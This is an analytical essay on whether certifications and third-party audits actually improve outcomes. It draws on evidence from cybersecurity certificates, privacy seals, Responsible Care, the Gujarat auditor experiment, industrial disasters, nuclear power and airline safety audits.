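One finding in the 2024 evaluation suggests that a management system can leave basic gaps. Among 53 organisations that had ISO/IEC 27001 but had never held Cyber Essentials, 42% said they met only some of the five technical controls. With so few organisations, the true share could be anywhere from about 30% to 55%. The organisations also assessed themselves, and some may have been thinking of a technicality. Still, the result is roughly what we would expect, because ISO/IEC 27001 lets companies choose their own safeguards.

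Gaps of this kind probably matter more in security than in workplace safety. Guarding nine of a factory's ten machines removes most of the danger from them, but an attacker blocked at nine entry points can still get in through the tenth.

The two certificates are hard to compare because many organisations hold both. In the evaluation, 26% of Cyber Essentials holders also had ISO/IEC 27001, and adopting it was the most common extra step they reported taking.

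### Certificates and the largest breaches

If no victim of the year's ten largest breaches held Cyber Essentials, that would be weak evidence that the certificate works, because few organisations hold it. In early 2024, about 31,000 of the UK's 5.7 million organisations did, or roughly 0.55%. If the certificate had no effect and breaches struck organisations at random, there would still be a 95% chance that none of the ten victims held it. The list would need about 540 breaches for that chance to fall to 5%.

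The error is to ignore the base rate, which is the share of organisations that hold the certificate. The conclusion also depends on which organisations are counted. The largest breaches mostly happen at large organisations, and about 31% of large UK businesses were certified. If that is the relevant group and certification made no difference to the risk of a breach, a list of ten victims would include no certified businesses only about 2.5% of the time. The same list would then be real evidence that certified businesses are safer, although it couldn't show that the certificate was the reason.

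Certified companies can also be breached. The card companies require businesses that handle payment cards to meet a common security standard, PCI DSS, which specifies many technical controls. The American retailer Target was certified as meeting it in September 2013. Later that autumn, attackers got into Target's systems through one of its contractors and stole the details of about 40 million payment cards. Such and colleagues cite the case as an example of a supply-chain attack.

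The Target case shows that a certified company can suffer an enormous breach within months of its audit, and that a company's certificate is little help if an attacker can enter through a supplier. It doesn't show that the standard is worthless, as critics often argue. Every large retailer had to meet the standard, so almost any large retailer that suffered a breach would have been certified. To judge the standard, we would need to know how many breaches there would have been without it.

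Compliance lapses found after a breach don't show that full compliance would have prevented it, unless someone inspects unattacked companies just as thoroughly. Investigators who search a company's systems after a breach will usually find some lapse, and they might find just as many at companies that nobody has attacked. So although victims have often fallen out of compliance by the time of an attack, as defenders of such standards commonly argue, that does little to defend the standards.

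The best-known security credential for individuals is probably CISSP, which requires an examination and normally five years' experience. There seems to be no good study of whether organisations whose staff hold it have fewer breaches. Such a study would be harder to do than the studies of doctors' examination scores, because a hospital can link each patient to a doctor, while a company's security depends on many people. Companies may also hire certified specialists in response to a breach, which would make the credential look harmful.

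### The controls or the certificate?

Any reduction in breaches among certified organisations probably comes mostly from the security controls they use. A certificate can prevent breaches only indirectly, by getting organisations to adopt controls they would otherwise lack or maintain controls they would otherwise neglect. Its effect therefore depends on how many organisations would have had weaker controls without it.

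Suppose that the controls halve an organisation's yearly risk of a breach, from 20% to 10%, that 80% of certified organisations would have had the controls anyway, and that 20% of uncertified organisations have them, as in the 2023 survey. Certified organisations, which all have the controls, then have a risk of 10%, and uncertified ones have an average risk of 18%, so certified organisations are 44% less likely to be breached. But without the scheme, the certified organisations' average risk would have been 12%. Certification has therefore reduced their risk by only about 17%, even though the controls halve the risk for an organisation that adopts them.

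If only half of the certified organisations would have had the controls anyway, the reduction would be 33%. The survey answers suggest the lower figure, and the interviews suggest a higher one. An insurer or large customer that wants fewer breaches should therefore require certification from suppliers that lack the controls now. It should probably ask for Cyber Essentials Plus, because a supplier that certifies only to win a contract has a reason to overstate its controls in a self-assessment questionnaire.

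## Why do some unsafe organisations pass, and can audits be made honest?

TRUSTe sold a seal that websites displayed to show that they handled visitors' personal data properly. It was the best-known seal of its kind in the 2000s, and Microsoft and eBay displayed it. TRUSTe relied mostly on applicants' self-assessments, so careless or dishonest sites could get the seal fairly easily.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked whether they did. He used ratings of about half a million of the most popular websites from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tested sites. The software entered a new email address in each site's sign-up form and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed the sites' programs on separate virtual computers and scanned for spyware. Edelman ran the same check on a stricter seal, BBBOnLine, run by the Better Business Bureau.

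| | Sites | Rated untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should therefore have trusted it slightly less after seeing TRUSTe's seal. The gap remained after Edelman adjusted for a site's popularity and type. It was smaller but still statistically significant among sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms, which gave them more ways to fail the tests.

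BBBOnLine's better result is less certain. If its sites were no better than average, we would expect about seven to fail, but three or fewer would still fail about 7% of the time by chance. Edelman writes that BBBOnLine's advantage also held among the more complex sites, but the published estimate for those sites is negative, so either the text or the table must contain a mistake.

### Why bad applicants can be the keenest

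A seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. In the sample, untrustworthy sites were more likely to hold the TRUSTe seal. About 0.38% of them had it, compared with about 0.17% of trustworthy sites.

Unsafe organisations can easily pass when a certifier checks very little. Suppose a seal for websites costs $3,000 a year. It brings an honest site $4,000 of extra business and a dishonest site $10,000, because more of the dishonest site's visitors would otherwise have been suspicious. Both sites buy the seal. If the certifier raises its fee to $5,000, the honest site drops out and the dishonest one stays, so the higher price makes the seal less informative.

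Now suppose the fee stays at $3,000, but the certifier makes holders stop selling their visitors' email addresses and checks that they have stopped. If the dishonest site earns $8,000 a year from selling addresses, the seal is worth only $2,000 to it, less than the fee, so it no longer applies. Both sites pay the same fee, so only the check can separate them, as in Spence's signalling model.

TRUSTe's checks seem to have been weak. Edelman reports that at first it required sites only to have a privacy policy. Some of its later rules repeated what the law or the credit card companies already demanded. It had revoked two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 without finding that any required a change at a member's site, a revocation or an on-site audit. Its members paid up to $7,999 a year, so each refusal or revocation would have cost it money.

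In theory, visitors should learn that such a seal is worthless and ignore it, after which nobody would pay for it. Edelman suggests that it survived because visitors learn slowly. Well-regarded companies had founded TRUSTe, partly to avoid government regulation of online privacy, and later members could benefit from the reputation of the early ones. If that is right, the membership should have got worse over time, and it apparently did. None of the 28 members in January 1998 later turned out to be untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of members in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. (These figures judge past members by their recent behaviour, so they would miss a site that had reformed.)

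### TRUSTe's reply

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of Edelman's study. It said that on average 12% of applicants did not earn certification, and that every site that earned it had to change something first. Edelman had singled out four sites as certified. TRUSTe said that two were no longer in the programme, and that a third had never been certified and was on the customer list because of a database error. It said the fourth was still certified and would have to submit its software to a new certification programme.

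The database error barely affects the result, since removing one site leaves 49 untrustworthy sites out of 923. The 12% failure rate is also consistent with the result, because a certifier can turn away one applicant in eight and still end up with worse members than average if enough bad sites apply.

TRUSTe's better argument was that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy. (Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.) SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe were measuring different things. Under TRUSTe's rules, a site could send any amount of email and offer spyware and still deserve the seal. Some of the 50 bad sites may therefore reflect the seal's narrow scope rather than careless auditing, but that is little better for visitors, who probably assumed the seal covered much more.

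BBBOnLine's privacy programme required more of applicants, who had to belong to their local Better Business Bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints and meet about three dozen privacy rules. But it had a backlog, issued only 631 certificates in all and eventually closed to new applicants. The Bureau's less demanding reliability seal had some 50,000 members, and Edelman found them somewhat less trustworthy than the members of the privacy programme. Thorough checks are slow and expensive, so a certifier that carries them out may lose most of the market to a less careful competitor.

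### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Something similar to the privacy seal case seems to have happened in the American chemical industry. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole industry, and by 1990 only 14% of Americans viewed it favourably. Its main US trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices, on subjects such as preventing pollution and handling emergencies.

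The codes set no limit on how much pollution a company could emit, and for years nobody outside the industry checked whether members followed them. Each company assessed itself once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

King and Lenox tested two theories about such a programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. One is that it can work without penalties because executives don't want to look bad in front of their peers, and members adopt new values and learn from each other. The other is that poor performers will join to improve their image and then do little. King and Lenox weighted each plant's reported emissions by toxicity and compared them with those of plants of similar size in the same part of the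 industry.

In 1990, the programme's first full year, members tended to pollute more than their direct competitors and to work in dirtier parts of the industry. Between 1990 and 1996 members did not improve faster than non-members, and in some models they improved more slowly. That slower improvement was no longer statistically significant once the model allowed for fixed differences between companies. But that estimate depends only on the few companies that joined or left during those years, so the model had little chance of detecting a difference.

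There are some innocent explanations. Large, well-known companies also joined more often, because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Members may have reported their emissions more honestly than non-members. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, and King and Lenox note that the programme may have helped by drawing attention to companies outside it.

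In a later study with more data, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimate that belonging to Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants outside it. Pollution was falling by about 4% a year across the sample, so this would have cancelled out nearly four years of progress. Because companies chose whether to join, the study relied partly on whether a company had belonged to the trade association before the programme existed. This helps only if pollution was not already changing differently at old members than at other companies, and it is hard to be sure of that. It seems safer to conclude that the programme didn't reduce pollution than that it increased it.

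### Fewer accidents?

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. In the raw data, members had more of these accidents, 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12 for non-members. After adjusting for selection, they estimated that the programme prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 member plants a year, a reduction of 69%.

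Members had a higher raw accident rate than non-members, so the estimate of such a large benefit depends on members having been very dangerous to begin with. It implies they would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants without the programme, nearly four times the rate at non-members.

That figure depends on an indirect argument about the kinds of pollution a company emits. US law requires companies to control certain hazardous air pollutants. A company that emits mostly these has to clean up anyway, so joining Responsible Care costs it little extra, and such companies did join more often. If a company's mix of pollutants is connected with accidents only through its membership, the mix can serve as an instrumental variable, as implementing the Israeli security guidance did in the study of cyberattacks. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that the equipment that cleans a plant's exhaust has little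 to do with preventing falls or explosions. But the mix also depends on what a plant makes, and some products are more dangerous to make than others, even within the same industry.

The estimate is also imprecise. It is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and the effect on fatal accidents isn't significant even at that level. Matching members with similar non-members may give a more accurate estimate, and it shows a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or roughly 30%.

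Still, a programme can reduce accidents without reducing pollution. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and leads to lawsuits and higher insurance premiums. Managers can prevent some explosions by paying more attention, and a report that the chief executive has to sign may make them do so. Reducing pollution usually means buying equipment, and most of the benefit goes to other people. A weak programme may be enough to get companies to do what is already in their interest.

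### When outsiders began to check

The trade association gradually tightened the programme. In 1996 it introduced voluntary reviews by people from other chemical companies. The programme required members to make their safety and environmental policies public. In 1998 a campaign group tested this by phoning members' plants with questions about the policies, and only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to answer.

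By 2002 the industry was responding to King and Lenox by saying that it had replaced the old codes. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that it had "a modernized management system" and a new security programme with third-party verification. From 2005 every member also needed outside auditors to certify its management system, which involved visits to its headquarters and a sample of its plants. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with directly helping the programme achieve its promise.

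The new rule allowed a direct test of outside certification, because from 2005 members needed a certificate and other chemical companies did not. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared the two groups before and after the change, using 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and found no statistically significant effect.

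The accident result is much weaker evidence than it sounds, because serious accidents are rare. An earlier version, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014), covered more plants but only 150 accidents in 16 years, 55 of them at members' plants. Its main estimate is that certification added 0.09 accidents per 100 plants a year, with a confidence interval from about 0.44 fewer to 0.62 more. Members averaged only 0.81 accidents per 100 plants a year, so the study might well have missed the effect even if certification had halved their accidents.

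Li and colleagues also repeated the earlier analysis of membership itself for 1995–2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents. They suggest that the benefit may have been limited to the early years, or that other companies had caught up. By 2002 the association recognised that the law had come to require much of what Responsible Care required. Certifying that companies do what the law already requires is unlikely to change much, as with the strict dental licences.

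### Symbolic adoption

An outside auditor can confirm that a company has a management system without finding out whether the system affects anything. Responsible Care's pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not specify how much or which ones. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices.

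A company adopts a standard symbolically when it holds the certificate but largely keeps its daily practice as it was. This is a separate problem from adverse selection, which concerns who applies. An average company can adopt a standard symbolically, and a dirty company that joins for its image may still improve.

A certificate can even make poor performers harder to spot. Without a common programme, companies would respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could learn from the differences. King and Lenox call the programme a possible "smoke screen" because all members can point to the same codes. After an accident, a member can also argue that it wasn't negligent because it followed accepted practice.

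Aravind and Christmann (2011) found that plants certified to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, differed in how thoroughly they put it into practice, and that the thorough ones had better environmental performance. All the plants held the same certificate, so customers could not have used it to tell them apart.

This may help explain why studies of ISO 14001 disagree. Two of the more careful ones, by Potoski and Prakash (2005) and by Toffel (2006), found that certified plants reduced their pollution more than others did. Certified plants could improve on average even if a large minority of them changed nothing. The average improvement also suggests that outside audits of management systems aren't always useless, despite the disappointing results from Responsible Care.

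### The Gujarat experiment

In the cases so far, the auditors may have been honest but given too little to check. The best evidence on whether auditors tell the truth comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where a second person can re-measure a plant's pollution and check whether it exceeds a legal limit.

Since 1996, Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to have yearly environmental audits. An auditor visits three times a year, measures the plant's air and water pollution, and sends a report to the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, as in ISO certification. On paper, the scheme had quite serious safeguards. The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose the right to audit.

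The regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different arrangement, run with the regulator. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to the new system.

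| | Old system (240 plants) | New system (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | Random assignment |
| Payment | The plant pays a negotiated fee | A central pool pays a fixed 45,000 rupees |
| Re-checks | None in normal practice | Engineering colleges repeat 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

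Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants under the old system, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's reading. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with actual chimney emissions.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke. Re-checks found that 59% did. Auditors put 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, where only 19% belonged. They also failed to identify many plants that were well below the limit, which suggests that they were often making up readings rather than measuring the pollution and lowering the result slightly. A figure just under the limit was convenient because it satisfied the client and attracted no attention.

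Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system were false passes. The new system cut this to roughly 5%, but auditors still misreported some results. They reported 39% of plants as just under the particulate limit, while re-checks found 14% there.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues found that these firms reported more pollution at the plants where they worked under the new rules, so the change did not come only from better auditors choosing the new system. The firms' staff clearly knew how to take an accurate reading. All of these firms also held the regulator's certificate, which counts against relying on auditors' qualifications alone.

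### Did the plants get cleaner?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, a difference Duflo and colleagues also describe as a 28% reduction. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. The change in air pollution was small and could have been due to chance.

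This result is less secure than the one about truthful reporting, because it depends partly on extremely high readings from a few plants under the old system. Limiting the influence of the most extreme 1% of readings reduces the estimate from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations, which is only borderline significant. The researchers argue for keeping those readings because the plants had long records of violations and their other samples were also very dirty.

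The share of readings that met the legal limits hardly rose, from about 57% to 60%, and the change could be due to chance. Pollution fell mainly at the dirtiest plants, because they had the most to fear from the regulator once auditors began reporting the truth. When the regulator's own inspectors found a reading up to one and a half times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in under 10% of cases, compared with over 70% for readings more than ten times the limit.

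Honest auditing reduced pollution because it gave accurate information to a regulator that was able and willing to shut plants down. About 10% of the plants had their utilities cut off at least once in the year before the experiment. A private certifier can only withdraw a certificate, which may matter much less to a plant than losing its electricity.

### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Linking auditors' pay to accuracy may have helped, since reported pollution jumped when this began at the start of the second year, but the timing wasn't randomised. Auditors under the old system also became more accurate after one of their plants was re-checked, which suggests that fear of exposure has an effect of its own.

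The parts of the reform probably depend on each other. If a central pool pays auditors but plants still choose them, auditors will compete to be lenient. If auditors are assigned at random but nobody repeats their readings, they can take bribes from a plant or save money by not visiting it. Re-checks are also less of a threat to auditors who know that leniency will bring them more clients. Duflo and colleagues make this argument too, and it is a good reason not to expect a proportional share of the benefit from copying only part of the reform.

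The reform also cost more. The fee was almost twice what plants had been paying, not counting the re-checks, and the researchers had to raise the money for the pool. Gujarat still adopted a version of the system in January 2015.

It would be harder to do the same for management-system certificates. A second engineer can measure the same chimney ten days later and get a comparable number, but two honest auditors may disagree about whether a company's managers take risk assessment seriously. A re-check would therefore be a much less accurate test of the first auditor. Other parts of the reform, such as assigning auditors and paying them from a pool, don't depend on physical measurements.

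The Gujarat experiment also gives reason to doubt the existing checks on certifiers. Accreditation bodies regularly assess certifiers, much as Gujarat's regulator recertified its audit teams, but the Gujarat auditors still reported false passes for more than a quarter of their readings. We can't infer that ISO auditors do the same, since Gujarat's audits were unusually cheap and everyone involved already distrusted them. But the experiment shows that false reporting can remain widespread for more than a decade despite formal safeguards.

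### Factory auditors elsewhere

The arrangement between auditor and client seems to matter outside Gujarat too. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined nearly 17,000 audits of conditions such as working hours and safety at factories that supply international companies. Auditors reported more violations when the buyer paid for the audit than when the factory did. They also reported more when they had not visited the factory before and when their team had more training or experience.

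The study was observational, and factories that pay for their own audits may have fewer violations to begin with. Nobody repeated the inspections either, so a longer list of violations could reflect a stricter auditor or a worse factory. Returning auditors reported fewer problems, although they should find them more easily because they already know the site. Some factories had presumably fixed what the auditor found the first time, but familiarity may also have made the auditor more lenient. This finding is perhaps the most awkward for certifiers, because a certificate normally lasts several years and it is convenient to send back the same auditor.

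## Does certification prevent rare disasters?

The studies of certified workplaces mostly counted injuries such as falls and strained backs, because these are common enough to compare. Certification that reduces these injuries may do nothing to prevent an explosion, which can have different causes. Explosions are also so rare that it is very hard to test directly whether certified plants have fewer.

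### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit after maintenance. According to the US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for over three hours without letting any out. The gauge showed the level falling, and the high-level alarm didn't sound. Liquid overflowed and shot out of a vent stack, forming a cloud of vapour that an idling truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

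The people who died were contractors working in or near temporary trailers that BP had placed close to the stack. They had just returned from a lunch celebrating the site's excellent injury record, according to Insurance Journal (2012). The record was real but a poor measure of danger. Twenty-three people had died at the refinery in the previous 30 years. The injury rate that OSHA uses leaves out deaths, and BP's version counted a death the same as any other injury.

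The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker panel, examined all five of BP's American refineries. It distinguished personal safety (preventing accidents such as slips and falls, which mostly hurt one worker) from process safety (preventing leaks, fires and explosions). BP was fairly good at personal safety and had mistaken its improving injury rate for evidence of process safety, but a company can neglect its alarms and corroded pipes for years without injuring anyone.

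The panel found that BP's process safety audits mainly checked that the required management systems existed, and BP doesn't seem to have used them to find out whether the systems worked. Auditors also kept finding the same faults, which suggests that nobody had dealt with the causes. The CSB describes a "check the box" mentality in which staff signed off safety requirements that they had not met. The audits were largely BP's own, but a certifier who relied on the same paperwork could easily have passed the refinery.

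OSHA made a similar mistake by focusing on workplaces with high injury rates. This seems to have reduced ordinary injuries, but the CSB found that it left OSHA with less attention for rare catastrophes.

Texas City shows that a plant can do well on injuries, the outcome most certification studies measure, and still be extremely dangerous. One company's record can't show that injuries and explosions are unrelated in general, and careless managers may well cause both.

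### How many disasters would a study need?

Suppose that a disaster strikes one in 1,000 uncertified organisations each year, and that certification reduces this by 20%, to 0.8 in 1,000. The number of organisation-years needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.001 and p₂ is 0.0008. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The first term is 7.84, the bracket is about 0.0018, and the difference squared is 0.00000004. So

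n = 7.84 × 0.0018 ÷ 0.00000004 ≈ 350,000

At that size, we would expect about 350 disasters in the uncertified group and 280 in the certified one. The American study of OHSAS 18001 analysed roughly 300 certified sites, and collecting enough data from that many would take more than 1,000 years. Even with all the holders of the roughly 56,000 OHSAS 18001 certificates that existed in 2009, it would take over six years, and the study would need as many uncertified sites for comparison.

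A larger effect is easier to detect. If certification halved the risk, about 47,000 organisation-years in each group would be enough. But for disasters that strike one organisation in 10,000 a year, all these figures are ten times larger. Smaller studies can easily mislead. In the Spanish fatality figures, for example, a few deaths may have produced the whole difference.

A certified group that has never had a disaster could still be at risk of one. If the yearly risk is p, the chance of going n years without a disaster is (1 − p)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. After n years without a disaster, the 95% upper bound on the yearly risk is therefore about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

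For example, if 300 certified plants all operate for ten years without a disaster, they accumulate 3,000 disaster-free plant-years. The upper bound on their annual risk is 3/3,000, or one in 1,000, the same as the risk at uncertified plants in the example above. Even a perfect record would therefore be compatible with certification having no effect on the risk.

The rule also assumes that the risk stays the same. The Baker panel warned that a long period without an accident can make people complacent, which raises the risk while the safety record still looks good.

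Researchers could partly avoid this problem by studying smaller failures that sometimes lead to disasters. The vent stack at Texas City had released flammable material in eight serious incidents in the years before the explosion, and neither BP nor the previous owner investigated them. If one plant in ten had such a release each year, a study could detect a 20% reduction with about 3,200 plant-years in each group. The study would be informative only if plants recorded their releases honestly and whatever prevented small releases also prevented large ones. The panel thought BP's system probably led to under-reporting.

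### The Ali Enterprises fire

On 11 September 2012, more than 250 people died in a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi. Three weeks earlier the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, a standard for working conditions that covers nine areas, including health and safety.

The organisation behind SA8000 doesn't inspect factories. A related body accredits certifiers, and one of these, the Italian company RINA, issued the certificate. According to the *Time line for the Ali Enterprises case* by Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour rights group, RINA never visited the factory. It subcontracted the inspection to RI&CA, a company without that accreditation.

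RINA said in a statement, quoted in Newsline's *When Foreign Watchdogs Fail*, that the audit ran from 22 June to 5 July and included ten days at the factory. The auditors reported enough fire extinguishers and fire buckets. KiK, a German retailer and major customer of the factory, had also relied on audits. It says in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Factory Fire in Karachi* that an independent auditor returned until there were no fire-safety findings left, most recently in December 2011.

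During the fire, locked exits and barred windows trapped many workers. Aleem Ahmed, who had worked at the factory for five years, told the Clean Clothes Campaign that extinguishers appeared only on days when auditors visited. RINA denies that its audit was at fault. In a statement published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, it says the factory met the standard at the time of the audit and that conditions were substantially different two months later.

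Either explanation would mean that the certificate described the factory during the audit and not on an ordinary day. Hospitals also seem to behave differently during inspections, but a factory can stage much more, since extinguishers are easy to bring in and take away. RINA's explanation is less convincing for the barred windows, which were probably there during the audit too.

In 2020 a court in Karachi convicted two men of starting the fire as part of an extortion attempt and sentenced them to death. We can't expect a certificate for working conditions to prevent arson, but fire exits should let people out however a fire starts.

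RINA has faced much less serious consequences. In 2018, survivors and labour groups took a case to the Italian office that handles complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. It can mediate but can't impose penalties. According to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit*, RINA refused to sign the resulting agreement, which would have led to payments to the families and required better auditing.

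### The Brumadinho dam

On 25 January 2019, a dam collapsed at an iron ore mine near Brumadinho in Brazil, and the flood of mining waste killed 270 people. The mine belonged to Vale, one of the world's largest mining companies. The Brazilian subsidiary of the German certifier TÜV SÜD had declared the dam stable four months earlier.

This check was much narrower and more technical than the one in Karachi. Engineers calculated a stability factor for a single structure, the dam that later failed, by comparing its strength with the forces acting on it.

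According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse*, TÜV SÜD's staff noticed that the dam did not reach the required safety factor, but instead of refusing to sign the declarations, they switched to a faulty calculation method that made the dam pass. TÜV SÜD denies wrongdoing. It told Agência Brasil (2026) that the declarations were legitimate and followed the law and technical standards, and that it has no legal responsibility for the collapse.

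If the first account is right, more expertise would not have helped, because the engineers already knew about the problem. Vale was paying them, as the plants in Gujarat paid their auditors, and refusing to sign would have put the contract at risk.

In 2020, Brazilian prosecutors charged TÜV SÜD with environmental crimes and five of its workers with homicide, according to Insurance Journal's *TÜV SÜD Hit by ‘Significant Damages’ Claim in Germany* (2021). The company no longer inspects dams. Criminal hearings of Vale and TÜV SÜD employees began only in February 2026 and should continue into 2027, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil* (2026). In April 2026, a higher court allowed the case against Vale's former chief executive to resume, according to Agência Brasil's *Former Vale head faces retrial over Brumadinho tragedy* (2026).

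In Germany, Munich prosecutors expect to finish their investigation in late 2026 or early 2027. A civil court there has had the victims' claim since 2019. After three days of hearings in May 2026, the court planned to hear a technical expert and witnesses, according to a statement from the claimants' lawyers, Pogust Goodhead's *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich* (2026). Legal liability could in principle make auditors more careful, but when it takes eight years or more to arrive, it probably influences them less than the risk of losing a client this year.

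### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and part of the reactor core melted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, considers the operators' performance a major reason the accident was so severe. The industry responded the same year by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect its own plants.

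INPO describes its current methods in NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report*. Each plant has a major review or a smaller visit about every two years. A full review team has traditionally had 18 to 25 experts. They watch operators deal with simulated emergencies and examine maintenance, engineering and management. Each plant gets a score from 1 to 5, and the company's chief executive hears the results in person.

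Claims Journal (2010) reports that chief executives also meet several times a year to discuss the evaluations, and that those whose plants are doing badly must explain why to the others. One executive said that when INPO's CEO calls, you call back immediately.

Since 2014, INPO has monitored plants' performance data continuously, rather than waiting two years to find out whether a plant is getting worse. Each specialist is responsible for about six plants. INPO also collects incident reports and distributes the lessons, so plants can train on near misses that happened elsewhere.

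An independent board separately accredits each plant's training programmes and renews the accreditation every six years. It can also put a programme on probation or withdraw its accreditation. According to the NRC's *Annual Report on the Effectiveness of Training in the Nuclear Industry*, the NRC endorsed this system in 1985. After a two-year trial, the report adds, evaluations judged it generally effective in improving training programmes, though that does not show whether it reduced accidents.

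The United States has had no meltdown since 1979, in about 4,500 reactor-years of operation, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of about one meltdown per 1,500 reactor-years. The risk before 1979 is even harder to estimate, because there were far fewer reactor-years and only one large accident. The absence of meltdowns is therefore weak evidence of how much the risk has fallen.

Smaller failures are more informative. INPO reports that unplanned shutdowns have become much less frequent and safety systems more reliable. It was describing its own success, but plants and the regulator can measure both. It is unclear how much of the improvement INPO caused. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry*, from the industry's trade association, NEI, jointly credits INPO, the NRC, and rules that focus attention on the largest risks. Equipment and operating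 experience presumably improved as well.

### Airlines on and off the register

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade association, runs a safety audit of how airlines manage and control their operations. Airlines that pass go on a register. IATA requires its members to stay on the register, which is also open to other airlines (IATA, 2026).

IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) gives the latest figures. Fatality risk adds up the share of people on board who died in each accident, so a crash with no survivors counts as one, whatever the size of the aircraft. IATA gives the overall fatality risk and the figure for airlines off the register, and we can use these to work out the figure for airlines on it.

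| Per million flights | On the register | Off the register |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents, 2025 | 0.98 | 2.55 |
| Fatality risk, 2024 | about 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Fatality risk, 2025 | about 0.09 | 0.45 |

Airlines on the register had a 62% lower accident rate. But the most common accidents were tail strikes, landing gear problems, aircraft leaving the runway and damage on the ground. These usually kill nobody, so this is again mostly evidence about less serious events.

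The fatality figures are much less stable. In 2024 the airlines off the register looked safer, and a year later they looked about five times as dangerous. They made only about eight million flights in 2025, so one crash with no survivors would add 0.12 to their figure. Averages over several years are better evidence. IATA (2026) reports a five-year fatality risk of 0.03 for its members, compared with 0.12 for all airlines, so airlines on the register probably have fewer deadly crashes.

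The audit may not be the reason for this gap. Airlines not on the register mainly fly turboprops, which had about four times as many accidents per flight as jets in 2025. But the type of aircraft can't explain the whole gap. IATA members' jets had 0.70 accidents per million flights, while jets as a whole had 1.03. Given the members' share of flights, other airlines' jets must have had roughly two per million.

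Location makes a larger difference. Airlines based in Africa had 7.86 accidents per million flights, while those in North Asia had 0.16. These regions differ in their airports, air traffic control, national regulators and the money available for maintenance. An airline in a rich country with a strict regulator will find the audit easier to pass and would have been safer even without it.

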